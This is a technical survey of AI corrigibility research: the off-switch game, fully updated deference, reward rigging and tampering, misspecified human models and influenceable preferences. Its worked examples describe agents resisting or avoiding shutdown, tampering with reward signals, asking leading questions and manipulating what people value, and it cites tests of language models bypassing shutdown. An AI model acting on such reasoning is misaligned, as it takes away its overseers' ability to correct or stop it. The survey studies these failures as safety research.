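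Suppose the household robot plans to clear out the shed, and the plan is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the owner allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it isn't.

The robot benefits from waiting only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switches the robot off with probability q, regardless of U, then waiting is worth (1 − q)E[U], which never exceeds the value of the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot has to treat the off switch as evidence about the reward.

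### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong response with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. As the robot becomes more confident in the plan, this threshold falls.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring | Defer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 − 10e | 0.40 |
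| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 − 10e | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

With equal stakes, the robot defers only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold, because deferring helps only if being stopped would change the robot's mind. A robot that is 99% sure it should act, with an owner who errs 5% of the time, would still be 84% sure after the owner pressed the switch, so it would go ahead if it could still decide for itself. If asking carries no penalty, advice from a fallible person can't lower the robot's expected return, but having to obey that person can.

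The robot defers more readily when the stakes are larger. If a bad plan were worth −500 instead of −10, the threshold at a belief of 0.99 would be about 0.34.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and let C be the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The gain from deferring is

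$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it for reasons unrelated to U. In their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's choices are weak evidence about U, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

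A person can also err because they lack information. An owner who knows exactly what they want may stop a good plan because they haven't seen something the robot has. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, acknowledge that the guarantees for rational people fail when the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world.

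### Fully updated deference

A robot has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose the same kind of plan comes up every evening and always has the same value. The robot's belief starts at 0.6, the owner errs 10% of the time, and the owner allows the plan on the first evening. The belief rises to 0.93. If the owner pressed the switch on the second evening, the two answers would cancel and the belief would return to 0.6, which still favours acting. A robot that considers only the second evening's reward therefore stops deferring after one approval.

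Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a stronger objection, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI. The objection is that a robot may resist being switched off now because it expects to learn the reward later.

For example, suppose the robot thinks its owner wants the spare room turned into a study, a nursery or a workshop. It starts on the study, and the owner reaches for the off switch. The robot rules out the study and considers the other two equally likely. The right room is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the owner switches the robot off and does the work without it, the result is worth 7. Finding out what the owner wants would take time worth 1.

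| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess between the nursery and the workshop | 5 |
| Accept being switched off | 7 |
| Avoid being switched off, find out, then build the right room | 9 |

If the robot could only guess or stop, it would accept being switched off, but the third option removes its reason to accept. The off switch is the only source of information in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed, and they had themselves warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

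The robot has a reason to defer only because what the owner does depends on what the owner wants, and any behaviour that depends on θ is evidence about θ. If a designer made the robot believe that it can't learn the reward by watching people, the robot would lose that reason to defer. When the uncertainty can't be resolved, the robot plans for the mean reward, as shown earlier.

### When the right reward isn't on the list

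If the owner wants a nursery or a workshop, the robot that avoids the switch gets them a better room. The danger is that they want neither, perhaps because they are selling the house and need the room empty. A robot that assigns this possibility zero probability will interpret every protest as evidence about which room to build.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programmer's sign error can defeat the off switch. A robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A person who knows θ advises the robot. With probability 0.1, the sign error has changed the robot's formula for the risky plan's value to 2 + 52θ.

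A robot with this error values the risky plan at 2 or 54, so it chooses that plan whatever the person advises. In the 5% of cases where the robot has the error and θ is 1, the person loses 50. The expected result is −1.05 even if the person advises perfectly.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because under the faulty formula stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. The robot is uncertain about θ, has the right prior and updates by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't consider that the formula might have a sign error. The inequality from the off-switch game doesn't protect the person, because it guarantees a benefit only under the robot's own beliefs.

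Carey also examines a safeguard that Milli and others proposed. The robot obeys for a trial period, and keeps obeying afterwards if its model has predicted the person's choices badly. The safeguard fails if the model treats two different actions as the same one. The robot then predicts every choice correctly, so it no longer has to obey after the trial and may perform the worse of the two actions.

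Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot can improve on a person's decisions only by sometimes departing from their orders, but that if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it still has some chance of acting badly no matter how long it learns.

### Should a confident robot defer?

One reply is that a robot with an accurate model should stop deferring. If it is rightly 99% sure about the shed and the owner errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4. Requiring the robot to defer to the off switch would then make the owner worse off on average.

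This is true, but the owner may have no way to check the 99% figure. If only 70% of such plans are good, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 6.5. The owner most needs the switch when the robot is overconfident, but that is also when the robot sees no reason to leave it working.

In an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, argued that a method for learning human values is real progress even if nobody can write the values down. He compared it to replacing a guess at the square root of a huge number with an algorithm that provably finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he replied that this doesn't help with shutdown, because a robot with a bad rule will learn what it can from people and then pursue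 the wrong goal, and a robot with a perfect rule still won't let people switch it off.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether designers can find a good enough learning rule. If they can, it does little harm for the agent to defer less as it learns, but otherwise its uncertainty about the reward isn't a dependable backup safeguard.

### Keeping the robot uncertain

A designer could deliberately make the robot less confident, for example by capping its belief that a plan is good at 0.9. The robot would then always defer to an owner who errs 5% of the time. Compared with acting on its own, deferring loses 0.4 per plan if 99% confidence would have been justified, and gains 2.5 if only 70% would have been.

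The cap offers some protection, but it can greatly reduce the robot's value. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing which plan to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from. The cap also doesn't protect against errors like the sign error in Carey's example. With that error, a robot that was completely unsure about θ would still value the risky plan at 28.

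Benavoli and colleagues argue for a more modest requirement, that the robot should have some measure of its uncertainty. In their version of the game, the robot learns the person's preferences from a set of comparisons, some of them mistaken. They first proved in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that deferring is never optimal if the person makes mistakes and the robot treats its estimate of the preferences as exact.

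They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used a single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that used different approximations to the posterior sometimes deferred, and their decisions were similar. So even a rough measure of uncertainty can preserve some deference, if the model is otherwise right.

### Choices that only look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues argue that robots also need to represent incomplete preferences, in which a person ranks neither of two options above the other. Suppose the owner is choosing between two sofas. One scores 8 for comfort and 2 for value for money, and the other 4 and 7. If forced to choose, the owner must weigh comfort against value for money, and may not weigh them the same way every time. If the weight on comfort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on value for money, the owner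 picks the comfortable sofa 36% of the time.

A robot that assumes one fixed reward will treat the person as someone who keeps making mistakes. If it is also certain of that reward, it will never defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that they can't compare the options. They criticise the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models, which forces people to pick one of two answers.

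When people can give this answer, the robot can learn a separate reward for each consideration. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in this case, no other action dominates deferring to a rational person.

This is a good argument for letting people decline to choose, but it doesn't show that safety requires it. In their argument, the robot that never defers has no uncertainty. A robot unsure of the reward may still defer to someone who seems inconsistent, just as the robot with the shed deferred to an owner who was wrong up to 40% of the time. The new guarantee is also weaker, because the robot may be unable to rank acting and deferring. Benavoli and colleagues have it do nothing in that case, which is safe only if doing nothing is harmless.

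### Making corrections easier to understand

A person's correction can also fail because the robot misreads it. In the block-building game described earlier, someone who wanted shape A could do nothing to get it from a robot that assumed they were acting as if alone. This happens whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below 1/3, regardless of how reliable it assumes the person is.

In their July 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible. Their remedy is for the robot to treat the person's action as a deliberate signal. This works from any starting belief that doesn't rule out the right shape. Their proof requires that every goal has its own signal, that signalling loses no reward, and that the person is perfectly rational and signals as the robot expects. The robot can quickly check the conditions on the game by going through the goals and the pairs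 of human and robot actions.

The assumption about the person becomes more demanding as the robot becomes more confident. The signal for A is clear only if someone who wants B would avoid giving it, and their reason to avoid it can be very small. The table applies the paper's formulas, with β = 1 for the simple robot that the signalling person imagines and a value of 1 for a correctly placed block.

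| Starting probability of A | How much someone who wants B gains by avoiding A's signal | Human β needed for the signal to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | about 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | about 270 |

With β = 1.7, a person picks the better action about 97% of the time when it is better by 2. With β = 270, they would have to act reliably on differences of a fiftieth of a block. A robot that starts out confident and wrong therefore needs an almost perfect partner. The example has only two shapes, both on the robot's list, and the method can't help someone who wants a third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test the example with people.

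### Requiring correction separately

"Corrigible" usually has a broader meaning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition from 2015, under which a corrigible system cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite its default incentives to resist. A designer can try to build in this cooperation regardless of what the system believes about the reward.

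If the designer in Carey's example hard-codes the robot to stop when told, the person can always recommend the safe plan, then press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 instead of a loss.

However, the rest of the robot still pursues its own reward. If a faulty robot can carry out the risky plan while avoiding the switch, it will, because it treats any press of the switch as a mistake. Giving the robot a large reward for stopping makes it stop even when it is working properly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, indifference, which changes the reward so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not it is stopped. Carey tested a simple version, in which stopping earns the robot the reward it would have expected from continuing. This robot doesn't avoid the switch if doing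 so slightly lowers its reward, but if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch, the robot avoids it and the large loss returns.

Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, which they can verify separately and which the rest of the system has a slight incentive to keep. He considers this feasible but doesn't build one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward, which is a more general reason to separate correction from reward. In its setting, some states are catastrophic for people, but the agent's reward function gives a positive reward to every action there except switching off. Switching off earns 0 for ever, so an agent that knows it is in such a state never prefers to switch off.

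Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot rank obedience above everything else. With only a finite bonus for obeying, the robot would disobey whenever enough tasks remained. If each task is worth 10 and obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 50, it obeys with four tasks left but not with six. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot couldn't choose between them. Their robot first compares plans by whether they follow the current instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers the tasks only to break ties. They call this preference non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience.

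They prove that such a robot neither blocks a shutdown the person has ordered nor causes one the person hasn't ordered. They suggest building the rule in, because a robot might not learn it from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer always shutting down or always staying on. As evidence that the problem is real, they cite tests in which language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

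This ranking doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain, so it doesn't weaken as the robot learns. But in their model the instruction arrives before the robot acts. A robot that obeys every instruction may still prefer not to receive one, since it can do more tasks while it is on. Stopping when told and never being told both count as full obedience, so the robot prefers whichever lets it do more tasks, and it has a reason to keep its owner from wanting to press the switch. Benavoli and colleagues don't analyze decisions over time, and note that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the switch later.

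## When the agent can influence what it learns, or its model is wrong

A robot that wants to avoid having its off switch pressed may also want to influence what else its owner tells it. For example, when cooking brings more reward than washing, the robot does better if its owner wants a cook. Even then, a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to bias the evidence, as long as θ never changes and the agent interprets evidence with the same probabilities it uses to predict it.

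### Why a Bayesian agent can't plan to change its mind

Let b_o be the agent's belief after it takes action a and observes o. To find the belief it expects to hold, average b_o(θ) over the possible observations and substitute Bayes' rule:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\,b_o(\theta)=\sum_o \Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\,\frac{\Pr(o\mid\theta,s,a)\,b(\theta)}{\Pr(o\mid s,b,a)}=b(\theta)\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\theta,s,a)=b(\theta)$$

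The probability of the observation cancels, and the remaining probabilities sum to one. The expected belief therefore equals the present belief, whatever the action. Repeating the argument shows that this holds for any number of steps and any policy, so the agent can choose how much it learns without changing its expected belief.

Suppose the robot has time for one job. Cooking is worth 10 if the owner wants cooking, washing is worth 4 if the owner wants washing, and the wrong job is worth nothing. The robot considers the two preferences equally likely. It can ask a neutral question, which the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, or a leading one, "Shall I cook, then?" An owner who wants cooking says yes to the leading question 95% of the time, and an owner who wants washing says yes 60% of the time out of politeness.

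The leading question gets a yes, the higher-reward answer, 77.5% of the time, but a yes raises the probability of cooking only to 0.61, while a no lowers it to 0.11. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these probabilities average 0.5. The robot prefers the neutral question because it is more informative.

Now suppose the designer has given the robot a fixed update rule that treats every answer as 90% reliable, no matter how the robot phrased the question. The robot has also learned from experience how often each phrasing gets a yes.

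| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief in cooking afterwards, by Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected return, by Bayes' rule | 6.30 | 5.55 |
| Average belief in cooking afterwards, by the fixed rule | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Expected return, as the fixed rule calculates it | 6.30 | 7.79 |

The robot with the fixed rule asks the leading question. It expects 7.79 and gets 5.55 on average.

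A third robot might wrongly assume, both when predicting answers and when interpreting them, that the phrasing makes no difference. It would have no motive to ask the leading question, but if it did ask it, its belief would still move to 0.72 on average. So the conservation result limits what an agent can intend, but doesn't make its beliefs accurate.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

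*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies reward learning without assuming that it follows Bayes' rule. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability Pr(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h. The agent tries to maximise whichever reward function it ends up with.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it produces,

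$$\sum_h\Pr(h\mid\pi)\sum_R\Pr(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy π, from the start and from any later point. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent only finds out about μ:

$$\Pr(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu\Pr(R\mid\mu)\Pr(\mu\mid h)$$

Learning about a fixed θ by Bayes' rule has this second property. By the same argument as above, every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

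The robot with the fixed rule can rig its learning, and a cruder rule leads to stranger behaviour. Suppose the robot has buttons marked "cook" and "wash", takes the last one pressed as what the owner wants, and loses 0.5 if it presses one itself. If it cooks without pressing anything, it gets 10 if the owner wants cooking and 0 otherwise, which it values at 5. If it presses "cook" first, it gets 9.5 or −0.5, but it values this at 9.5 because it then takes cooking to be what the owner wants. So it presses the button, although this leaves it 0.5 worse off whatever the owner wants.

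Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, but that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the optimal policy does.

One test of the idea uses a small grid where an agent chooses a career by asking its parents. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and the agent loses 0.1 with each move. The father is nearer than the mother. The ordinary learner treats both careers as equally likely until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. The table scores each agent by the mother's answer, which counts as correct in this experiment.

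| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Return it calculates | True return | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
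| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent knows what its mother will say but makes the trip anyway, because her answer counts only once the agent hears it. In the second, the agent avoids a question because it already knows the answer and would earn less after hearing it.

The third row is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". But the agent can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct career depends on which parent the agent asks, so no fact about the world determines it beforehand.

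A chess example shows the weakness more clearly. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Either way, each colour has a probability of 1/2 of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

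Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can be peculiar. In the third row, if both parents say "banker", it would assign the agent one and a half times the banker's reward, minus half the doctor's. A learning process can therefore match a Bayesian learner on average without being sensible.

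The counterfactual learner in the last column avoids all this by estimating what it would have learned under a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The agent must predict a world that never happened, and somebody has to choose a sensible default. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

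### Reward as a target and reward as evidence

An agent that receives a reward signal can try to maximise the signal itself or treat it as evidence about θ. Both approaches lead to the same behaviour until the agent can tamper with the signal.

Suppose the owner thanks the household robot by tapping a button in an app, and the robot can tap it too. Over ten evenings, a robot that maximises taps does no chores and collects a reward of 10. If the robot instead maximises the owner's actual gratitude, its own taps are worthless. It would make those taps regardless of what the owner valued, so they are equally probable under every θ and leave its belief unchanged. It therefore does the chores, which gives the 6.37 calculated earlier.

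This protection depends on the likelihoods. If the robot's model attributes every tap to the owner, the robot will treat tapping as another chore that might please them. Starting from a flat prior, three taps would give tapping a posterior mean of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the dishes, and the robot would give up its other chores even though its goal is still to please the owner.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the same distinction throughout. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward initially gives it for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, and standing on certain tiles changes its settings. An optimal agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates its plans.

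| How the agent evaluates future states | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever the program will pay at the time | Changes the settings so that both pay, and collects both |
| By the present program, foreseeing that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present program, as if it would go on using it | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
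| By the designers' true aim, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues show that the last agent, the Bayesian one, has only one reason to influence the user's data, which is to make them more informative about θ. The result assumes that the data affect neither the physical state nor the true reward, and that θ carries no information about how the world changes.

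Wanting more information can itself be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. A Bayesian agent avoids this only if its reward hypotheses penalize the interrogation enough. They also note that the agent can't learn the likelihoods from its own experience, because it never observes θ. The designer has to supply them, but the usual noisily rational model doesn't describe data from someone the agent has manipulated.

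An agent can also leave the reward program intact but falsify its input, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over its camera. One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the camera image. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe the diamonds are real. This works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are encoded in a neural network's activity.

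### Certain and wrong

If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of each observation. A wrong model of the human can have much the same effect even if the true reward starts with a probability of 1/2.

Suppose the owner values either clean dishes or a sorted desk, and does one of these chores every morning. The robot assumes that they choose the one they value three times out of four. This owner values the desk, but washes the dishes on 60% of mornings because dirty plates get in the way. Each morning of dishes multiplies the odds that the owner values dishes by 3, and each morning at the desk divides them by 3. After 50 mornings, 30 of them with dishes, the odds are

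$$3^{30-20}=59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the wrong answer. Perfect information would now appear to be worth less than 0.00002 an evening, so the robot stops asking questions and washes the dishes.

The evidence was good. If the robot had known that owners who value the desk wash up on 60% of mornings, the same 50 observations would have made it 94% sure of the desk. With its wrong model, more data would only have made it more confident, because belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts the observed behaviour, even if none predicts it well. The dogmatic priors described earlier prevent an agent from collecting evidence, whereas this robot had plenty.

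The robot also usually becomes confident when every hypothesis on its list is equally wrong. Suppose the owner values neither chore and picks one each morning by tossing a coin. After 100 mornings, there is a 76% chance that the robot is at least 98.8% sure of one hypothesis, because one chore usually gets picked more often by chance, and each extra morning triples the odds in favor of the matching hypothesis.

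Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list. A designer could separately calculate that, if the first robot's conclusion were right, the owner would wash the dishes on 30 or fewer of 50 mornings only 1.4% of the time.

### Measuring the damage from a wrong human model

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested a mistake that designers are likely to make, which is to assume that people are always noisily rational. It compared reward inference that makes this assumption with inference that is given the simulated person's actual type of irrationality. In random MDPs and a car environment, the wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead may take a small nearby reward because they don't notice a larger one farther off. A robot that assumes noisy rationality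 infers that the larger reward isn't much better.

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper bag, and infers that they like bright packaging. The purchase is not evidence of that preference, because the shopper saw only one option.

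They simulated such errors on four grids where a robot has to reach a goal and may cross lava. Regret here means the true reward lost compared with using the correct set of options.

| Is the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some right, some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | All the right ones, plus extras | 0.228 | 1.6 |
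| No | Some right, some missing, some extra | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no important difference to the robot's behaviour. The large losses in the last row came from a few cases where the person's best available option was the worst one on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have too many options instead of too few. But in a fifth grid, where simulated people considered only routes that end at the goal, a robot that assumed one extra route still had a regret of 0.666.

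*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly correct human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model for every state and reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

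Under an extra condition, the error can't be so disproportionate. Let θ̃ be the inferred reward parameters, π* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. The condition, log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

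Their experiments support the more hopeful result. They simulated people who misjudge the dynamics or care too little about the future, and recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a model trained on those recordings. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that correct inference finds a unique answer. The experiments are evidence that better human models help, but they don't test cases where different rewards explain the same behaviour.

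### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Someone who pursues a reward perfectly behaves like someone who always chooses the worst action under the opposite reward. An owner who eats ice cream every evening might therefore love it, hate it, or eat it out of habit without caring either way, and watching them never changes the odds between these explanations. If the three are equally likely and buying more ice cream is worth 1, −1 and 0 respectively, the robot will always value buying it at 0.

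In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this. They define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that knows only the behaviour therefore can't rule out a reward function under which its own policy has at least half the maximum possible regret.

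Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three ice cream explanations are close to that limit, because each needs only the list of what the person does and a line or two of code. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any realistic account gives an opposite account of almost the same length.

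Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and they call some of its steps only semi-formal. The basic difficulty doesn't depend on either. If we know that someone plans perfectly, watching them in more situations can help distinguish between the rewards they might have, but it isn't guaranteed to help when we don't know how they plan. The designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. People seem to share some of these already, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

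Some ambiguity remains even with the right planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, and they expect both this ambiguity and errors in the human model to persist in all but very narrow domains. Behaviour also can't reveal a reward function's scale, which matters to an agent that averages over several candidates, as the example of dishes and a desk showed. Armstrong and Mindermann dismiss this ambiguity about scale.

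### Preferences that change

So far θ has stayed fixed. If people's preferences can change, and the agent's actions affect how, the expected belief after an action becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[b'(\theta')\big]=\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta'\mid\theta,s,a)\,b(\theta)$$

which depends on a. The agent can now expect to move its belief towards an easy reward without misreading any evidence, because it can change the fact that the belief is about.

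Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which each action may change both the physical state and θ. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into someone who rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system counts Bob's rating at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps is worth

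$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

so it pays whenever H is above 2.

Adding θ to the hidden state lets an agent predict such changes, but it doesn't determine which preferences should be used to evaluate the result. A planner that scores each step with the current θ implicitly chooses to use Bob's rating at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
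|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything they wanted before |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still change them |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
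| The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
| One version of the person that the designer selects | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every possible version, none of which may prefer inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Scoring an agent by the person's initial preferences gives it no incentive to change those it is scored on, but can still lead it to act against the preferences the person later has. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant scored by his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is then worth −10 under his new preferences.

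Shortening the agent's horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when the only possible preference change is irreversible, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if the agent can get a higher average reward after the change than without it. A short horizon removes that incentive but creates others. For example, clickbait raises engagement now but lowers trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

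Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that designers should model an agent's influence on people, since agents affect people anyway. In their POMDP, the hidden state includes a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and the reward has one component for the task and one for satisfaction. For example, a robot might slow down to rebuild a user's trust. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that whatever lets an agent influence people for good also lets it manipulate them, which they call influential inseparability. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may change someone's trust, but leave such safeguards to future work.

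The preliminary evidence comes from a study in which students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently while others watched. The watchers' ratings of the robot's competence had a correlation of 0.69 with these instructions. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but the watchers were mostly judging it correctly. The study doesn't test whether a robot can change what people value, or whether a planner rewarded for satisfaction would be honest.

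### Whether there is a fixed reward to learn

A more basic objection is that there may be no true θ. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives three reasons. First, facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, in which case no single reward function can represent them. Third, a capable system changes the world in which people formed their concepts, so "consent", for example, may mean something different once users are emotionally attached to an assistant. Spizzirri applies this to assistance games, arguing that it is already a value judgement to assume a person has a utility function.

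Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, reach a similar conclusion from a narrower problem. People choose a reward function based on what they believe the robot can do. For example, an owner who thinks the robot can't climb onto the table won't penalise climbing. Sreedharan and Mechergui prove that sometimes no single reward function produces the expected behaviour in both the task the person imagines and the real one. They propose that the robot instead infer the person's expectations, such as which states it should reach or avoid.

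The best reply is that θ can stand for something less than a complete theory of anyone's values, such as a set of expectations, as Sreedharan and Mechergui propose, or a rule that already takes circumstances into account. An owner who wants soup in winter and salad in summer has one fixed reward function if the state includes the season. For a bounded job such as laying a table, some hypothesis only has to fit well for as long as the job lasts. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and thinks the danger begins when the specification stops responding to what it governs. Carroll and colleagues add that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

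This reply is weaker for an agent that acts widely and for years. A BAMDP agent keeps updating its belief, but only over the hypotheses in its prior. When those hypotheses no longer cover the owner's needs, someone outside the agent has to add new ones. The agent gives the missing hypotheses zero probability, so it calculates that adding them can only make its later decisions worse. It therefore has no reason to ask for the change and may have a reason to resist it.
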